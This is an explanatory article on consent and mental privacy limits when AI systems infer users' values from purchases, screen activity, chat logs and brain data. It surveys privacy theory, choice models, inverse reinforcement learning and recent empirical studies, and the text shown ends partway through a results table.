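# Consent and mental privacy limits on inferring human values for AI

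## What value extraction, consent and mental privacy mean

Value extraction, or value inference, means concluding what a person values from data in which they did not state it. Software can attempt this using purchases, clicks, chatbot conversations and, to a limited extent, recordings of brain activity. The person rarely sees the result. Whether it requires their permission is a question in the philosophy of privacy, the medical ethics of consent, and data protection law.

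Suppose a user named Mara asks an AI assistant for help three times in a month. First, she asks it to edit a note telling her manager that she is ill. Then she asks for a budget, and chooses one that keeps money for train tickets to her parents' town but drops an evening course that might have led to a promotion. Finally, she asks for help wording a message to her father, because she wants to visit him in the same week as a work deadline. By the end of the month, the assistant's notes on her include "puts family above career", which she never said and may never have explicitly thought.

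### Values, preferences and beliefs

The line attributes a value to Mara. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and act as guiding principles in a person's life. A preference is narrower because it ranks particular options, here tickets over a course. It may or may not reflect a value. Perhaps the course just had bad reviews. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) separate both from beliefs, meaning what a person views as true. Beliefs can also produce the same budget. If Mara thinks the course would never get her promoted, dropping it is no evidence of how much she cares about promotion.

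Among the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory, the closest to "family" and "career" are benevolence (care for the welfare of people one sees often) and achievement (personal success by the standards of one's society). Schwartz places these in conflict because pursuing one's own success tends to get in the way of helping those who need it. The assistant's line is therefore a claim about which value Mara would give up for the other. The best evidence for it comes from moments when she cannot have both, and her month contained perhaps two.

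Mara herself may not be able to confirm it. Schwartz (2022) writes that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions and notice them mainly when an action would serve one cherished value but work against another. Values also change with circumstances, and people give most values more weight when they are easier to attain and less when they are blocked. Values last longer than preferences, but a line that was true in a month when Mara's father needed her may be false a year later.

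### Disclosure, memory and inference

Mara disclosed to the assistant that she was ill and wanted to see her father; disclosure means telling someone a fact about oneself. Memory is what the assistant retains of this. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the pieces of earlier input that a system extracts and reuses, verbatim or in paraphrase, to personalize a later answer. It defines inference as drawing conclusions that the input does not directly state. In an example close to Mara's, Alice asks ChatGPT for a short email requesting sick leave. From that request, the language model can plausibly work out her role at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health.

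They describe the process as two steps. The first extracts explicit facts from the messages, such as that the user wants a sick note and woke up with a fever again. The second combines those facts with older ones to produce statements about the person, each with a degree of confidence. In one of their examples, it produces the statement that the user may feel work pressure while sick, with 78 percent confidence. A user model is a stored set of such statements, or of numbers that serve the same purpose.

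Monteiro and colleagues point out that the words of Alice's email carry little information about her rank or health. The model supplies the rest from general knowledge of workplaces and of how such traits are distributed in the population. A conclusion about Mara is therefore partly about people who write the way she does, and it can be false even if every remembered fact is correct. Deleting the sick note from the assistant's memory also doesn't necessarily delete what the assistant concluded from it.

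### Why developers want to know

Instructions often leave out preferences that an assistant needs to know. When Mara asks for a message to her father, she does not say whether she would rather be frank about her illness or spare him the worry. Asking her about every such choice would soon defeat the purpose of having an assistant, and applying one default to everybody would ignore differences in what people want. Yun and colleagues cite a survey in which AI practitioners stressed fairness while the general public put safety, privacy and performance first, and they expect individuals to differ in still finer ways than groups do.

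The remaining option is to estimate what Mara in particular values and act on the estimate. This is one route to personalized alignment, which means fitting a system's behavior to an individual user's values and not only to a population's. The option is more tempting for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, because designers of "proactive" agents want them to understand a user's situation and goals without being told.

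Estimates of a person's values can draw on behavior, conversation or brain signals. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, recalls how the retailer Target used purchase records to identify pregnant customers. Yun and colleagues had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, then compared an AI system's estimates of their values with their own questionnaire answers and found moderate agreement. Brain signals come mainly from functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and EEG, which picks up electrical activity. Susser and Cabrera (2023), in *Brain Data in Context*, stress that such recordings reveal little about a mind until someone links them to behavior or other measurements and interprets them. Purchase records also need interpretation before they indicate a person's values.

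### Autonomy and mental privacy

Autonomy means governing one's own life by reasons and values one accepts as one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who compare the autonomous person to an independent government that manages its territory by its own policies. Autonomy can count in favor of the inference about Mara, because an assistant that knows her plan can help her carry it out. It can also count against the inference if the assistant attributed the plan to her and she never saw it, because some of her decisions then follow a standard she has not accepted.

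Mental privacy is a person's control over, or protection from, others' access to their thoughts, feelings and values. Much of the writing on it concerns the brain, as do the proposed legal rights called neurorights. But the review *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* quotes a definition that covers mental information from both neural data and "proxy data" that indicate a person's cognitive or emotional state. A month of chat messages could count as proxy data under that definition.

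Ienca (2026), in *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, also distinguishes between narrow and broad senses of mental privacy. The narrow sense concerns the decoding of a person's current thoughts, feelings and intentions. The broad sense concerns statistical inferences about traits and dispositions, which Ienca thinks can wrong someone even if nobody has decoded any of their thoughts. Ienca is writing about brain data, but the line about Mara is the same kind of statistical claim, drawn from a different source.

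Scholars have long disagreed about whether privacy consists in control over information or in limited access to it. On the control account, which Susser and Cabrera illustrate with Alan Westin's definition, privacy is a claim to determine when, how and to what extent information about oneself reaches others. On the access account, a person loses privacy only when someone actually accesses the information. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, defends the access account with the example of a diary left in a coffee shop. Half an hour later, the owner finds it on the table of a stranger, who has kept it shut and hands it back. Macnish argues that the owner lost no privacy, despite having no control over the diary for those thirty minutes.

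Macnish thinks the half hour still involved harm. Losing control of the diary leaves the owner vulnerable and raises the risk that somebody will read it, and this harm can be greater than that of an actual privacy violation. *Too Much Info*, by contrast, gives reasons to favor the control account of the right to privacy.

The diary example fits Mara's case poorly. An employee may never read the line about her, and it is not obvious that software drawing a conclusion counts as someone gaining access. The line also isn't in anything she wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Information Technology* describes informational privacy in a way that does cover the line, because it includes control over technology that can generate information about oneself, as well as over access to information that already exists.

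### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of its social setting. Patients, for example, give up no privacy when they tell doctors intimate things about their bodies. The theory requires a full description of a flow before anyone judges it, covering the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the terms of transmission (the "transmission principle"). Consent is one of many possible terms, along with confidentiality, notice, sale and legal compulsion.

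| | Mara has her sick note edited | The provider sells its conclusion about her |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Mara | The company that runs the assistant |
| Recipient | The company that runs the assistant | An advertiser |
| Subject | Mara | Mara |
| Type of information | Her illness, as she describes it | How she ranks family and career |
| Terms of transmission | For help with the note | For payment, without her knowledge |

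The two columns differ in nearly every respect. The harder case lies between them, when the assistant draws its conclusion and creates a new type of information that nobody has sent. Nissenbaum rejects reasoning she says is common among companies, that if they hold the original data legitimately, they may derive whatever they can from it. If the norms let a social network learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, the network may not calculate it from a list of friends either. She is even willing to consider applying the norms for inferred information to the data that could reveal it, so that records of vitamin purchases would fall under the stricter norms for information about pregnancy.

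A breach of norms is only a presumption against a practice. The next step is to weigh the interests of the people it affects, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting, and these can justify a new flow of information. Judgments about AI assistants may have to rest mostly on this second step, since the setting is so young. Susser and Cabrera reach a similar position on brain data. They find no existing norms to compare against, so they ask directly whether a flow does harm and whether it suits the purposes of its context.

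### Valid consent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes consent as one person agreeing to let another do something to them, under a certain description. Mara agreed to let the assistant use her messages under the description "editing a note". That does not mean she also agreed under the description "working out what I care about".

For consent to be valid, the person must be competent to make the decision, and the party asking must disclose what it proposes, including the main risks and the alternatives. The person must understand this information and agree voluntarily, without coercion or controlling interference. They must also be able to withdraw consent later. Research participants may leave a study at any point, and a patient's current refusal overrides any earlier agreement. Disclosure and understanding are separate conditions, and Bromwich and Millum (2013) hold that consent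 can be valid even if the person has not understood everything the other party had to disclose.

These conditions developed around interventions in the body, and they may not fully apply to inferring values. The same encyclopedia entry compares two things a doctor might do without asking. Performing a testicular exam would be a serious transgression, while looking carefully at a mole on the patient's cheek from across the desk might not violate informed consent at all. Someone who thinks value inference is harmless will liken it to looking at the mole, because Mara put her messages in front of the assistant and it examined them closely. Someone who thinks it is an intrusion can answer that what she cares about most is more intimate than any patch of skin.

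### Collecting, inferring, keeping and using

Some of this disagreement arises because the assistant's provider does four things that are easily confused. It collects Mara's messages, draws a conclusion from them, keeps the conclusion and uses it. People judge these steps differently. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences from their own chat histories and collected ratings of 215 of them. The average comfort rating was about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 users rated at least one inference as uncomfortable. Many objected to conclusions drawn from text they had provided for a task, such as a class assignment or a job advertisement. One wanted an inference that was useful in a single chat to expire when that chat ended.

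Participants' comfort varied most with how an inference was used. It averaged 3.75 when the platform used the inference to improve its own conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it and 2.34 when outside tools acted on it. The participants were few, mostly young and at ease with AI, and the inferences came from a research tool, so the gap between recipients is more informative than the high overall average.

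Discomfort does not settle whether the assistant has wronged Mara, or whether the wrong lies in collecting the data, drawing the conclusion, keeping it or using it. A defender of the control account can object to the collection if Mara had no real say over where her messages went. On Nissenbaum's view, drawing the conclusion may itself breach a norm, however the provider got the messages. Keeping the conclusion turns a guess about one month into a description of her that carries over into every later conversation. Susser and Cabrera observe that people constantly infer each other's states of mind and that we generally regard this as morally unproblematic. Someone persuaded by this may object only when the provider uses the conclusion to sell Mara something.

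## Inferring values from behavior and choices

A system needs a theory of how people choose before it can infer from Mara's budget that she "puts family above career". Researchers usually assume that people tend to choose what they value, but sometimes don't. They avoid the simplest theory, that people always pick the option they value most, because it can't plausibly explain inconsistent choices. If Mara bought fair-trade coffee on Monday and ordinary coffee on Tuesday, that theory would imply that she cared about coffee workers for only one day.

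### The noisy-choice model

The standard version of this assumption is the noisy-choice model, or Boltzmann rationality, which *Human irrationality* (2021) calls the most popular model of its kind in this research. It gives each option a utility, a number for how much the person wants that option overall. The probability that they choose an option is proportional to:

exp(β × utility of the option)

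The probability that a person chooses an option is this quantity divided by its sum over all available options. The parameter β (beta) represents how reliably the person picks the better option. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), a β of 0 describes someone who chooses at random, and as β grows toward infinity the person always takes the best option. Between these extremes, people choose consistently when one option is much better and less consistently when two are close.

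Two derivations support using this formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that if an observer knows only that a person's choices are good enough on average, the formula gives the probability distribution that fits this knowledge without further assumptions about how the person chooses. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports another derivation, in which a person starts out indifferent and has limited energy for finding out which option is best. Chatbot developers use the formula to learn a reward model from people's comparisons of two answers, and they can fit such a model to a single user.

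### An example with coffee

Mara's shop sells ordinary coffee and a more expensive fair-trade one, and she buys the fair-trade coffee 4 times in 5. The system compares two explanations. Someone who cares about labor conditions would buy it with probability 0.8 each time. Someone indifferent to them would buy it with probability 0.4, because they slightly prefer to save the money. In the noisy-choice model with β set to 1, this means the fair-trade coffee has 1.39 more utility than the ordinary one for the first person and 0.41 less for the second. Before seeing any purchases, the system assigns a probability of 0.3 to Mara caring about labor conditions.

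The starting odds that she cares are 3 to 7. Each fair-trade purchase doubles these odds, because a person who cares is twice as likely to make it as one who doesn't (0.8 against 0.4). An ordinary purchase divides the odds by three, because a person who cares is a third as likely to make it (0.2 against 0.6). After four fair-trade purchases and one ordinary one, the odds are 16 to 7, a probability of about 0.70.

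That number depends on what happened in the shop, and the purchase records may not show it.

| What happened | Probability that Mara cares |
|---|---|
| She made five separate, free choices | 0.70 |
| She chose fair-trade once and repeated it from habit, except on a day when it had sold out | 0.46 |
| On the four fair-trade days, the shop had no other coffee | 0.13 |
| Fair-trade coffee also tastes better, and the system gives a prior of 0.2 that she buys it only for the taste | 0.51 |

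If Mara buys fair-trade coffee out of habit, her four purchases count as only one piece of evidence. If the shop had nothing else on those four days, she had a real choice only once, and she bought the ordinary coffee, which suggests that she doesn't care about fair trade. Taste is the hardest explanation to rule out, because when the fair-trade coffee tastes better, someone who buys for taste behaves exactly like someone who cares about fair trade. The system could watch Mara buy a thousand coffees without learning why she chooses fair-trade. It would need to see what she buys in a shop where the better-tasting coffee isn't fair-trade.

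The system can also misjudge β. With the same utilities and the same five purchases, assuming a β of 2 raises its confidence that Mara cares to 0.76. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* finds that overestimating β is particularly harmful, since the system then treats mistakes as evidence of what a person values. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes letting β vary with how reliable each piece of feedback is likely to be. If a system could tell when Mara was tired, it could then give less weight to what she bought at those times.

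### Inverse reinforcement learning

Buying coffee is a single choice between two products, whereas Mara's month was a sequence of decisions in which money spent on trains limited what she could do later. In reinforcement learning, software learns the behavior that earns the most of a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behavior and searches for the reward that best explains it.

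The system might begin by guessing that Mara gets three points for a visit to her parents and one for progress at work, and loses a point for every $50 she spends. It works out how someone with those rewards would plan the month, compares the plan with what she did, adjusts the points and tries again. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes how these methods developed. The earliest methods looked for the reward under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later work applies the noisy-choice formula to whole sequences of actions.

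Developers often prefer to learn a reward rather than copy behavior, because a reward carries over to new situations. A system that only copied Mara's budget would be of little use if she moved to her parents' town and no longer needed train tickets.

The noisy-choice formula treats mistakes as random, but many are systematic. Suppose Mara always means to book her tickets early, leaves it until the last day and pays double. Because she makes the same mistake every time, it doesn't average out as random slips would, and the system infers that she likes booking late. Researchers can add a particular bias to the model, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and estimate it together with the person's preferences, but they then have to decide which of her habits are biases.

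### Separating values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behavior alone cannot determine a person's values. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a "planner", which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the actions. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward. The proof uses a planner that produces the same behavior whatever the reward is.

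Several explanations therefore fit everything Mara does. She might care about labor conditions and choose fairly well. She might hate everything she seems to like and consistently choose against her own preferences. She might want nothing and still act this way, or she might want to do exactly what she does at each moment and never make a mistake. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows how she would act in every situation.

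One natural way to choose among explanations of a person's behavior is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the person's wants and her planning adds almost nothing to the program. Explanations on which she wants nothing, or wants to do exactly what she does, are about as short as possible because they contain little beyond a description of her behavior. A sensible explanation is probably longer because it also has to specify how strongly each bias affects her. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim informally and call it a conjecture.

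No one would design an assistant to assume that Mara hates everything she buys, and people often agree about what others want and when they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few of these assumptions, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer values. The theorem therefore leaves value inference possible, but the results always depend partly on assumptions that the system's builders chose.

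The choice of assumptions matters morally as well as technically. Suppose Mara scrolls on her phone until 2 a.m. most nights. One developer assumes that behavior shows what people want, so its assistant finds her more to scroll through. Another assumes that late-night scrolling is a lapse, so its assistant locks her phone. The developers have the same data but disagree about which of her actions express values she accepts as her own, and her autonomy depends on that distinction. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

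People from different backgrounds also make different assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and that the order of questions changed how people described their own values. They point out that an account of someone's values and errors therefore also reveals something about the person who produced it.

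The developer could ask Mara about the scrolling. Formally, her answer is one more piece of behavior, and the system has to assume that it is sincere and considered. That assumption seems easier to defend than a stranger's guess about her bad habits, and asking gives her a say in which habits count as bad. Even with her answer, there may be no complete reward function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that human motivation does not entirely reduce to preferences or utility functions.

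### Facebook Likes

An older line of research predicted people's traits without a theory of choice, using patterns found in the behavior of others who had already disclosed theirs. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, did this with the Facebook Likes of 58,466 US volunteers. They made a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, compressed the columns into 100 underlying dimensions and fitted regressions that predicted traits from them.

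Political and religious views are the traits in the study that come closest to values. Using Likes, the model scored 85 percent at telling Democrats from Republicans and 82 percent at telling Christians from Muslims. These scores are the probability that the model can tell which is which when given one randomly chosen member of each group, not the share of users it classified correctly. In the religion sample, 90 percent of users were Christian, so guessing "Christian" every time would have classified 90 percent of them correctly. For personality, predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and at most 0.30 for the other three traits.

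Few of the Likes that helped predict a trait obviously revealed it. Fewer than 5 percent of the users labeled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, and liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Keeping quiet about a trait therefore offers limited protection once enough other people have disclosed it. Kosinski and his coauthors warned that companies, governments or even friends could apply such methods to many people without their consent or knowledge, and that even a wrong prediction could endanger someone.

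*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a computer model's personality predictions from Facebook Likes with the judgments of people's Facebook friends, in a sample of 86,220 volunteers. The model's judgments correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own questionnaire scores, and the friends' judgments at 0.49. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the model needed 10 Likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse.

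The comparison was somewhat unfair to the friends, who filled in a 10-item questionnaire while the volunteers had answered 100 items. "Accurate" also meant close to how people described themselves. The model did predict outcomes such as substance use and political attitudes better than the friends did, though, and it predicted some outcomes better than the volunteers' own ratings. Later reviews found weaker results. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarizes two meta-analyses of personality prediction from social media. One found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40, depending on the trait, and the other found an average of 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9 percent of the variation between people. An advertiser with millions of targets could profit from a correlation of that size, but it is too weak to support a confident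 statement about Mara.

### The General User Model

Language models removed the need for a table of Likes or a list of options. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system called the General User Model (GUM), which can learn about a person from almost anything on their screen. It takes screenshots as the user types and clicks, and a model that can read images describes what is on the screen and what the user did. A language model turns the descriptions into statements about the user, each with a written reason, a confidence score from 1 to 10 and an estimate of how soon it will go out of date. The system then looks up older statements on the same subject and revises them.

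In one of the paper's examples, the system observes the user switching between a draft and a cooking video, and infers with confidence 6 that they periodically view ice cream recipes while writing. After the user sends recipes to a colleague during a meeting, it infers with confidence 10 that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user. "Distract" implies that the user would rather be working, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

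The researchers first tested GUM on the last 200 emails of each of 18 people, who judged 76 percent of its statements accurate. Every statement with the maximum confidence was correct. Simpler versions, without the full ability to look up and revise older statements, were about as accurate (73 and 74 percent), perhaps because many true statements about a person are easy to make. The full system's main advantage was in its confidence scores. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, was 0.17 (lower is better), but giving every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18. In a second test, five people let the system watch their screens for five days and rated 79 percent of its statements accurate. Its Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from giving every statement 50 percent confidence. The error came from too little confidence, which Shaikh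 and colleagues consider safer than too much.

Some of the statements that participants marked correct were about priorities, such as that one participant prioritized communicating with an adviser over communicating with others. One participant found such statements judgmental, while another felt validated by a statement about stress. Monteiro and colleagues later adapted GUM to produce the inferences they showed to ChatGPT users.

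GUM stores its statements on the user's own computer, where the user can edit or delete them. Its core runs on open models so that people could eventually use it without sending data to an AI company, although in the studies the models ran on the researchers' servers. Before the system learns from an observation, an audit step based on Nissenbaum's theory uses a language model to identify what type of information it contains, whom it concerns and who would receive it, and blocks things like bank passwords.

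Participants flagged 7 of 180 statements as violating their privacy preferences. One flagged two and was surprised that the system named friends, who had no say. Another flagged three and traced the problem to a phishing email that the system had mistaken for a real interest. The audit estimates what the user would be willing to share, so it also makes an inference about the user. In the screen study, it assumed it could save sensitive topics because one participant had discussed them with other people, but the participant wanted a stricter standard.

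### From activity to motives

GUM mostly describes what people do, while two systems from 2026 are designed to explain why. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to group a day's observations that seem to share a motive or conflict with each other. The model writes an "insight" about each group, then repeats the process across days. Nine people rated these insights and GUM's results on a scale from −3 to 3. The insights scored much higher for revealing something important about who they were (1.17 against −0.37) and somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). The accuracy difference was not statistically significant, but nine people are too few to rule out a real loss.

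There is some evidence that such insights help users. In a separate test, 12 people rated suggestions from an assistant that used the insights as better at meeting their underlying needs than suggestions based only on the task (4.60 against 3.84 out of 7). They found both equally useful in the moment. But the system's mistakes could be personal. It told one participant that cooking with friends was getting in the way of his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad, yet the comment still made him wonder whether he had a problem. The insights about another participant were skewed because the system had observed her only during spring break.

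In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) accept that more data or better models cannot always settle which goal an action serves. Someone planning a move may want a stable home for a growing family, or to leave a community where they no longer belong. Their system, Tempo, therefore begins with twelve questions about the user's life, including their priorities. It then monitors the screen, proposes long-term goals and lets the user rewrite them, and later inferences cannot overwrite those edits. After a week, the 14 participants rated 80 percent of its goals accurate, compared with 79 percent for a version without the questions. But they said 87 percent of its goals reflected their priorities, compared with 73 percent without the questions, which took only a few minutes to answer.

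People may also accept a flattering or vague description too easily. Sapkota and colleagues report that several participants approved goals without checking the evidence, and they mention the Barnum effect, in which people take general personality descriptions as uniquely their own. Some participants also behaved differently because the system was monitoring them, including one who blocked WhatsApp entirely. Testing whether a system can predict what a person will do next doesn't depend on that person's self-image. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026), a system trained to make such predictions matched what users did about 26 percent of the time when it was most confident. The test is demanding, and a close friend who knew Mara's values well might also fail it.

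Not all of the newer systems keep GUM's privacy design. Tempo stores its results on the user's computer but sends screenshots to Google's Gemini models, under a university agreement that bars Google from training on them. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a local agent that also considers whether the user accepted, dismissed or ignored its recent suggestions, so users give it information even by ignoring it. Sapkota and colleagues warn that a map of someone's goals may be more sensitive than any screenshot used to make it, and recommend protecting it like a login credential.

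## Inferring values from conversations with AI systems

A screenshot can show that Mara dropped the evening course, but she may tell a chatbot why. People explain their decisions to chatbots, complain to them and ask them for advice, so chat logs often contain reasons that purchase records and screenshots lack. *Beyond Memorization* (2023), an early study by Staab, Vero and colleagues, used public Reddit profiles to examine what large language models can infer from everyday text. According to a summary by Yun and colleagues, the models inferred sensitive attributes from harmless-looking text nearly as well as people could, at a fraction of the cost. The lower cost matters because few organizations would pay someone to read an ordinary person's messages for a month.

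### From messages to value scores

A system can turn Mara's messages into a score for each of her values in four stages. It collects the messages, extracts facts or topics from them, infers attributes such as her occupation or personality, and then scores her values. Some systems skip a stage. A wrong guess at an early stage can carry through to the scores without being marked as a guess.

Even extraction involves interpretation. Dash (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analyzed 2,050 entries from the memories of 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96 percent of them without a request from the user. About half (52 percent) contained psychological insights about the user. Most entries (84 percent) had a direct basis in the conversation, and the rest had a weaker one. A Ukrainian article, InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026),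 gives an example from the study in which a user asked for bands similar to Nirvana and ChatGPT stored that the user loves Nirvana. The user may love Nirvana, or may have been making a playlist for a friend. OpenAI has introduced a more advanced memory system since Dash collected the data, so the percentages describe an older version.

For the last stage, Yun and colleagues used a standard psychological survey, the Portrait Values Questionnaire. It has 57 items, such as "It is important to them to be wealthy", three for each of the 19 values in a refined version of Schwartz's theory. People answer on a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A language model can answer the same items on someone's behalf from their chat log. Each value's score is the mean of its three answers minus the person's mean over all 57, which corrects for some people's tendency to agree with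 nearly everything.

Suppose a model answers 6, 5 and 5 for Mara on the items about caring for people close to her, and her mean over the whole survey is 4.2. Her score for that value is the average of the three answers minus 4.2, or 1.13. Answers of 4, 4 and 3 on achievement give a score of −0.53. "Puts family above career" is now a difference of 1.66 points, which looks more like a measurement than the sentence did, though both come from the same messages.

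### Attributes that survive redaction

Companies and researchers often remove names and explicit personal details from chat logs before sharing them, but a reader may still be able to infer a good deal about the users from what remains. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) use "exposure" to mean what a system can recover from a conversation. They had a language model play 240 users, each with a profile from a US health survey, who were seeking emotional support from a chatbot. They told the model to treat personal information as private by default and not to volunteer it.

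A separate model then tried to reconstruct the profiles from the conversations alone. It recovered 33 to 41 percent of each profile, and its first guess was right for 76.5 percent of the attributes it inferred. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health. A model given a profile may hint at its details more regularly than a real person would, but Wang and colleagues found a similar overall volume of disclosure in real counseling transcripts.

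Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had agreed to donate. They used an open language model, Llama 3.3, to find messages in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and removed those messages. The same model then predicted each user's age bracket, gender and country from the rest. They scored the predictions with the F1 score, which combines how often a guess is right with how many members of each group the model finds, and has a maximum of 1.

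| Attribute | Language model | Classifier using text features | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

For country and gender, the model typically needed only the first 5 percent of a user's history to settle on the right answer. Place names may partly explain the country result. The paper's introduction describes a step that deletes named entities such as places and organizations, but the methods section describes using it only for a separate count of disclosures. Brazilian users also tended to reveal their country by writing in Portuguese, which ordinary redaction would not hide.

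The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It correctly identified only half of the 360 women and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. When it named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or the United Kingdom in 113 of 124 cases. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of its explanations and found four recurring assumptions: that technical topics indicate a man, technical skill indicates a Westerner, fluent English indicates an American and contemporary interests indicate a young person. A model's explanation doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, but here the explanations match the errors. A woman who writes software is therefore less likely than a male colleague to have her gender inferred correctly, but more likely to receive advice or advertising meant for someone else.

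Religion and voting preference are more closely related to values than age or country are. Zaman and Garimella also predicted both from the ChatGPT logs of 212 of the Indian participants, with F1 scores of 0.71 for religion and 0.52 for voting preference. YouTube searches predicted religion better (0.83). Of the four data sources, ChatGPT logs predicted voting preference best, though still not very well.

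People rarely state their religion or political views outright. The study's classifier found personal information in 34.5 percent of 1.24 million messages, but only 4.5 percent of those flagged messages were about religion or political views. Even the 34.5 percent may be too high, because the classifier's instructions were to assume that users are asking about themselves unless they clearly indicate otherwise. The Nirvana entry involves the same assumption. A system that infers someone's values from their chats will mostly have to use messages about other things.

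### Personality in ChatGPT logs

Personality traits describe how people tend to behave, not what they value. One conscientious person may work hard because they want to succeed, and another out of respect for tradition. Still, personality studies give some idea of how much psychological information ordinary chats contain.

The largest of these studies, from ETH Zurich, is *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026). The researchers collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained small language models to put each person into one of three classes for each of the "Big Five" traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion and openness. The models did better than chance in several cases. For extraversion, accuracy was 44 percent higher than the baseline when the conversations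 concerned relationships and personal reflection.

The 44 percent gain is relative, not a gain of 44 percentage points. If the baseline were one in three, as with random guesses among three equal classes, accuracy would rise to 48 percent, and the model would still be wrong about most people. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) gives 61 percent as the highest accuracy in the study. The models did best on agreeableness and emotional stability, did poorly on conscientiousness, and improved with longer chat histories.

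How accurately personality can be inferred from a chat log also depends on the chatbot's instructions. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) found that when a chatbot was instructed to draw out information about personality, its estimates correlated at 0.44 on average with people's questionnaire scores. The average was 0.22 after more natural conversation, and markedly lower with a default assistant. A developer can therefore make a chatbot much better at profiling by changing its instructions, which users normally don't see. Even with real interviews, good estimates aren't guaranteed. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on 555 interviews in which people reflected on recent experiences, and concluded that the models' ability to infer personality from natural language was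 still limited.

People are also poor judges of how precise such a profile is. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people answer 20 open questions in short chats with a language model and then complete a standard questionnaire. Correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, so the scores often differed considerably. Yet participants rated the accuracy of both profiles at about 4 out of 5 on average. This is a reason for caution about accuracy figures based on users' own judgment, including those for the General User Model.

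### A month of conversation with Day

The study by Yun and colleagues is the most direct test of whether a model can infer values from casual conversation. The 20 participants texted with a chatbot called Day, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions were to behave like a curious friend and did not mention values. On average, participants sent 159 messages and spent 3.3 hours chatting, although the study required only 40 minutes. Their topics included rodeos, video games and burnout.

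Participants also completed the 57-item survey themselves, and a model answered it for them from the chats. Its answers were identical to theirs 30.1 percent of the time and within one point 63.6 percent of the time. Two people answering at random on a six-point scale would match 17 percent of the time and come within one point 44 percent of the time, so the model clearly learned something, though less than the 63.6 percent figure suggests. For whole values, the rank correlation between the model's results and the participants' was about 0.58. Part of that may reflect priorities that most people share. A model that ranked friends above power for everyone would get some of the ranking right without reading any messages.

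The results for individual values help separate these possibilities. The last column below shows weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that penalizes large misses more than small ones. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 29% | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46% | 79% | 0.41 |
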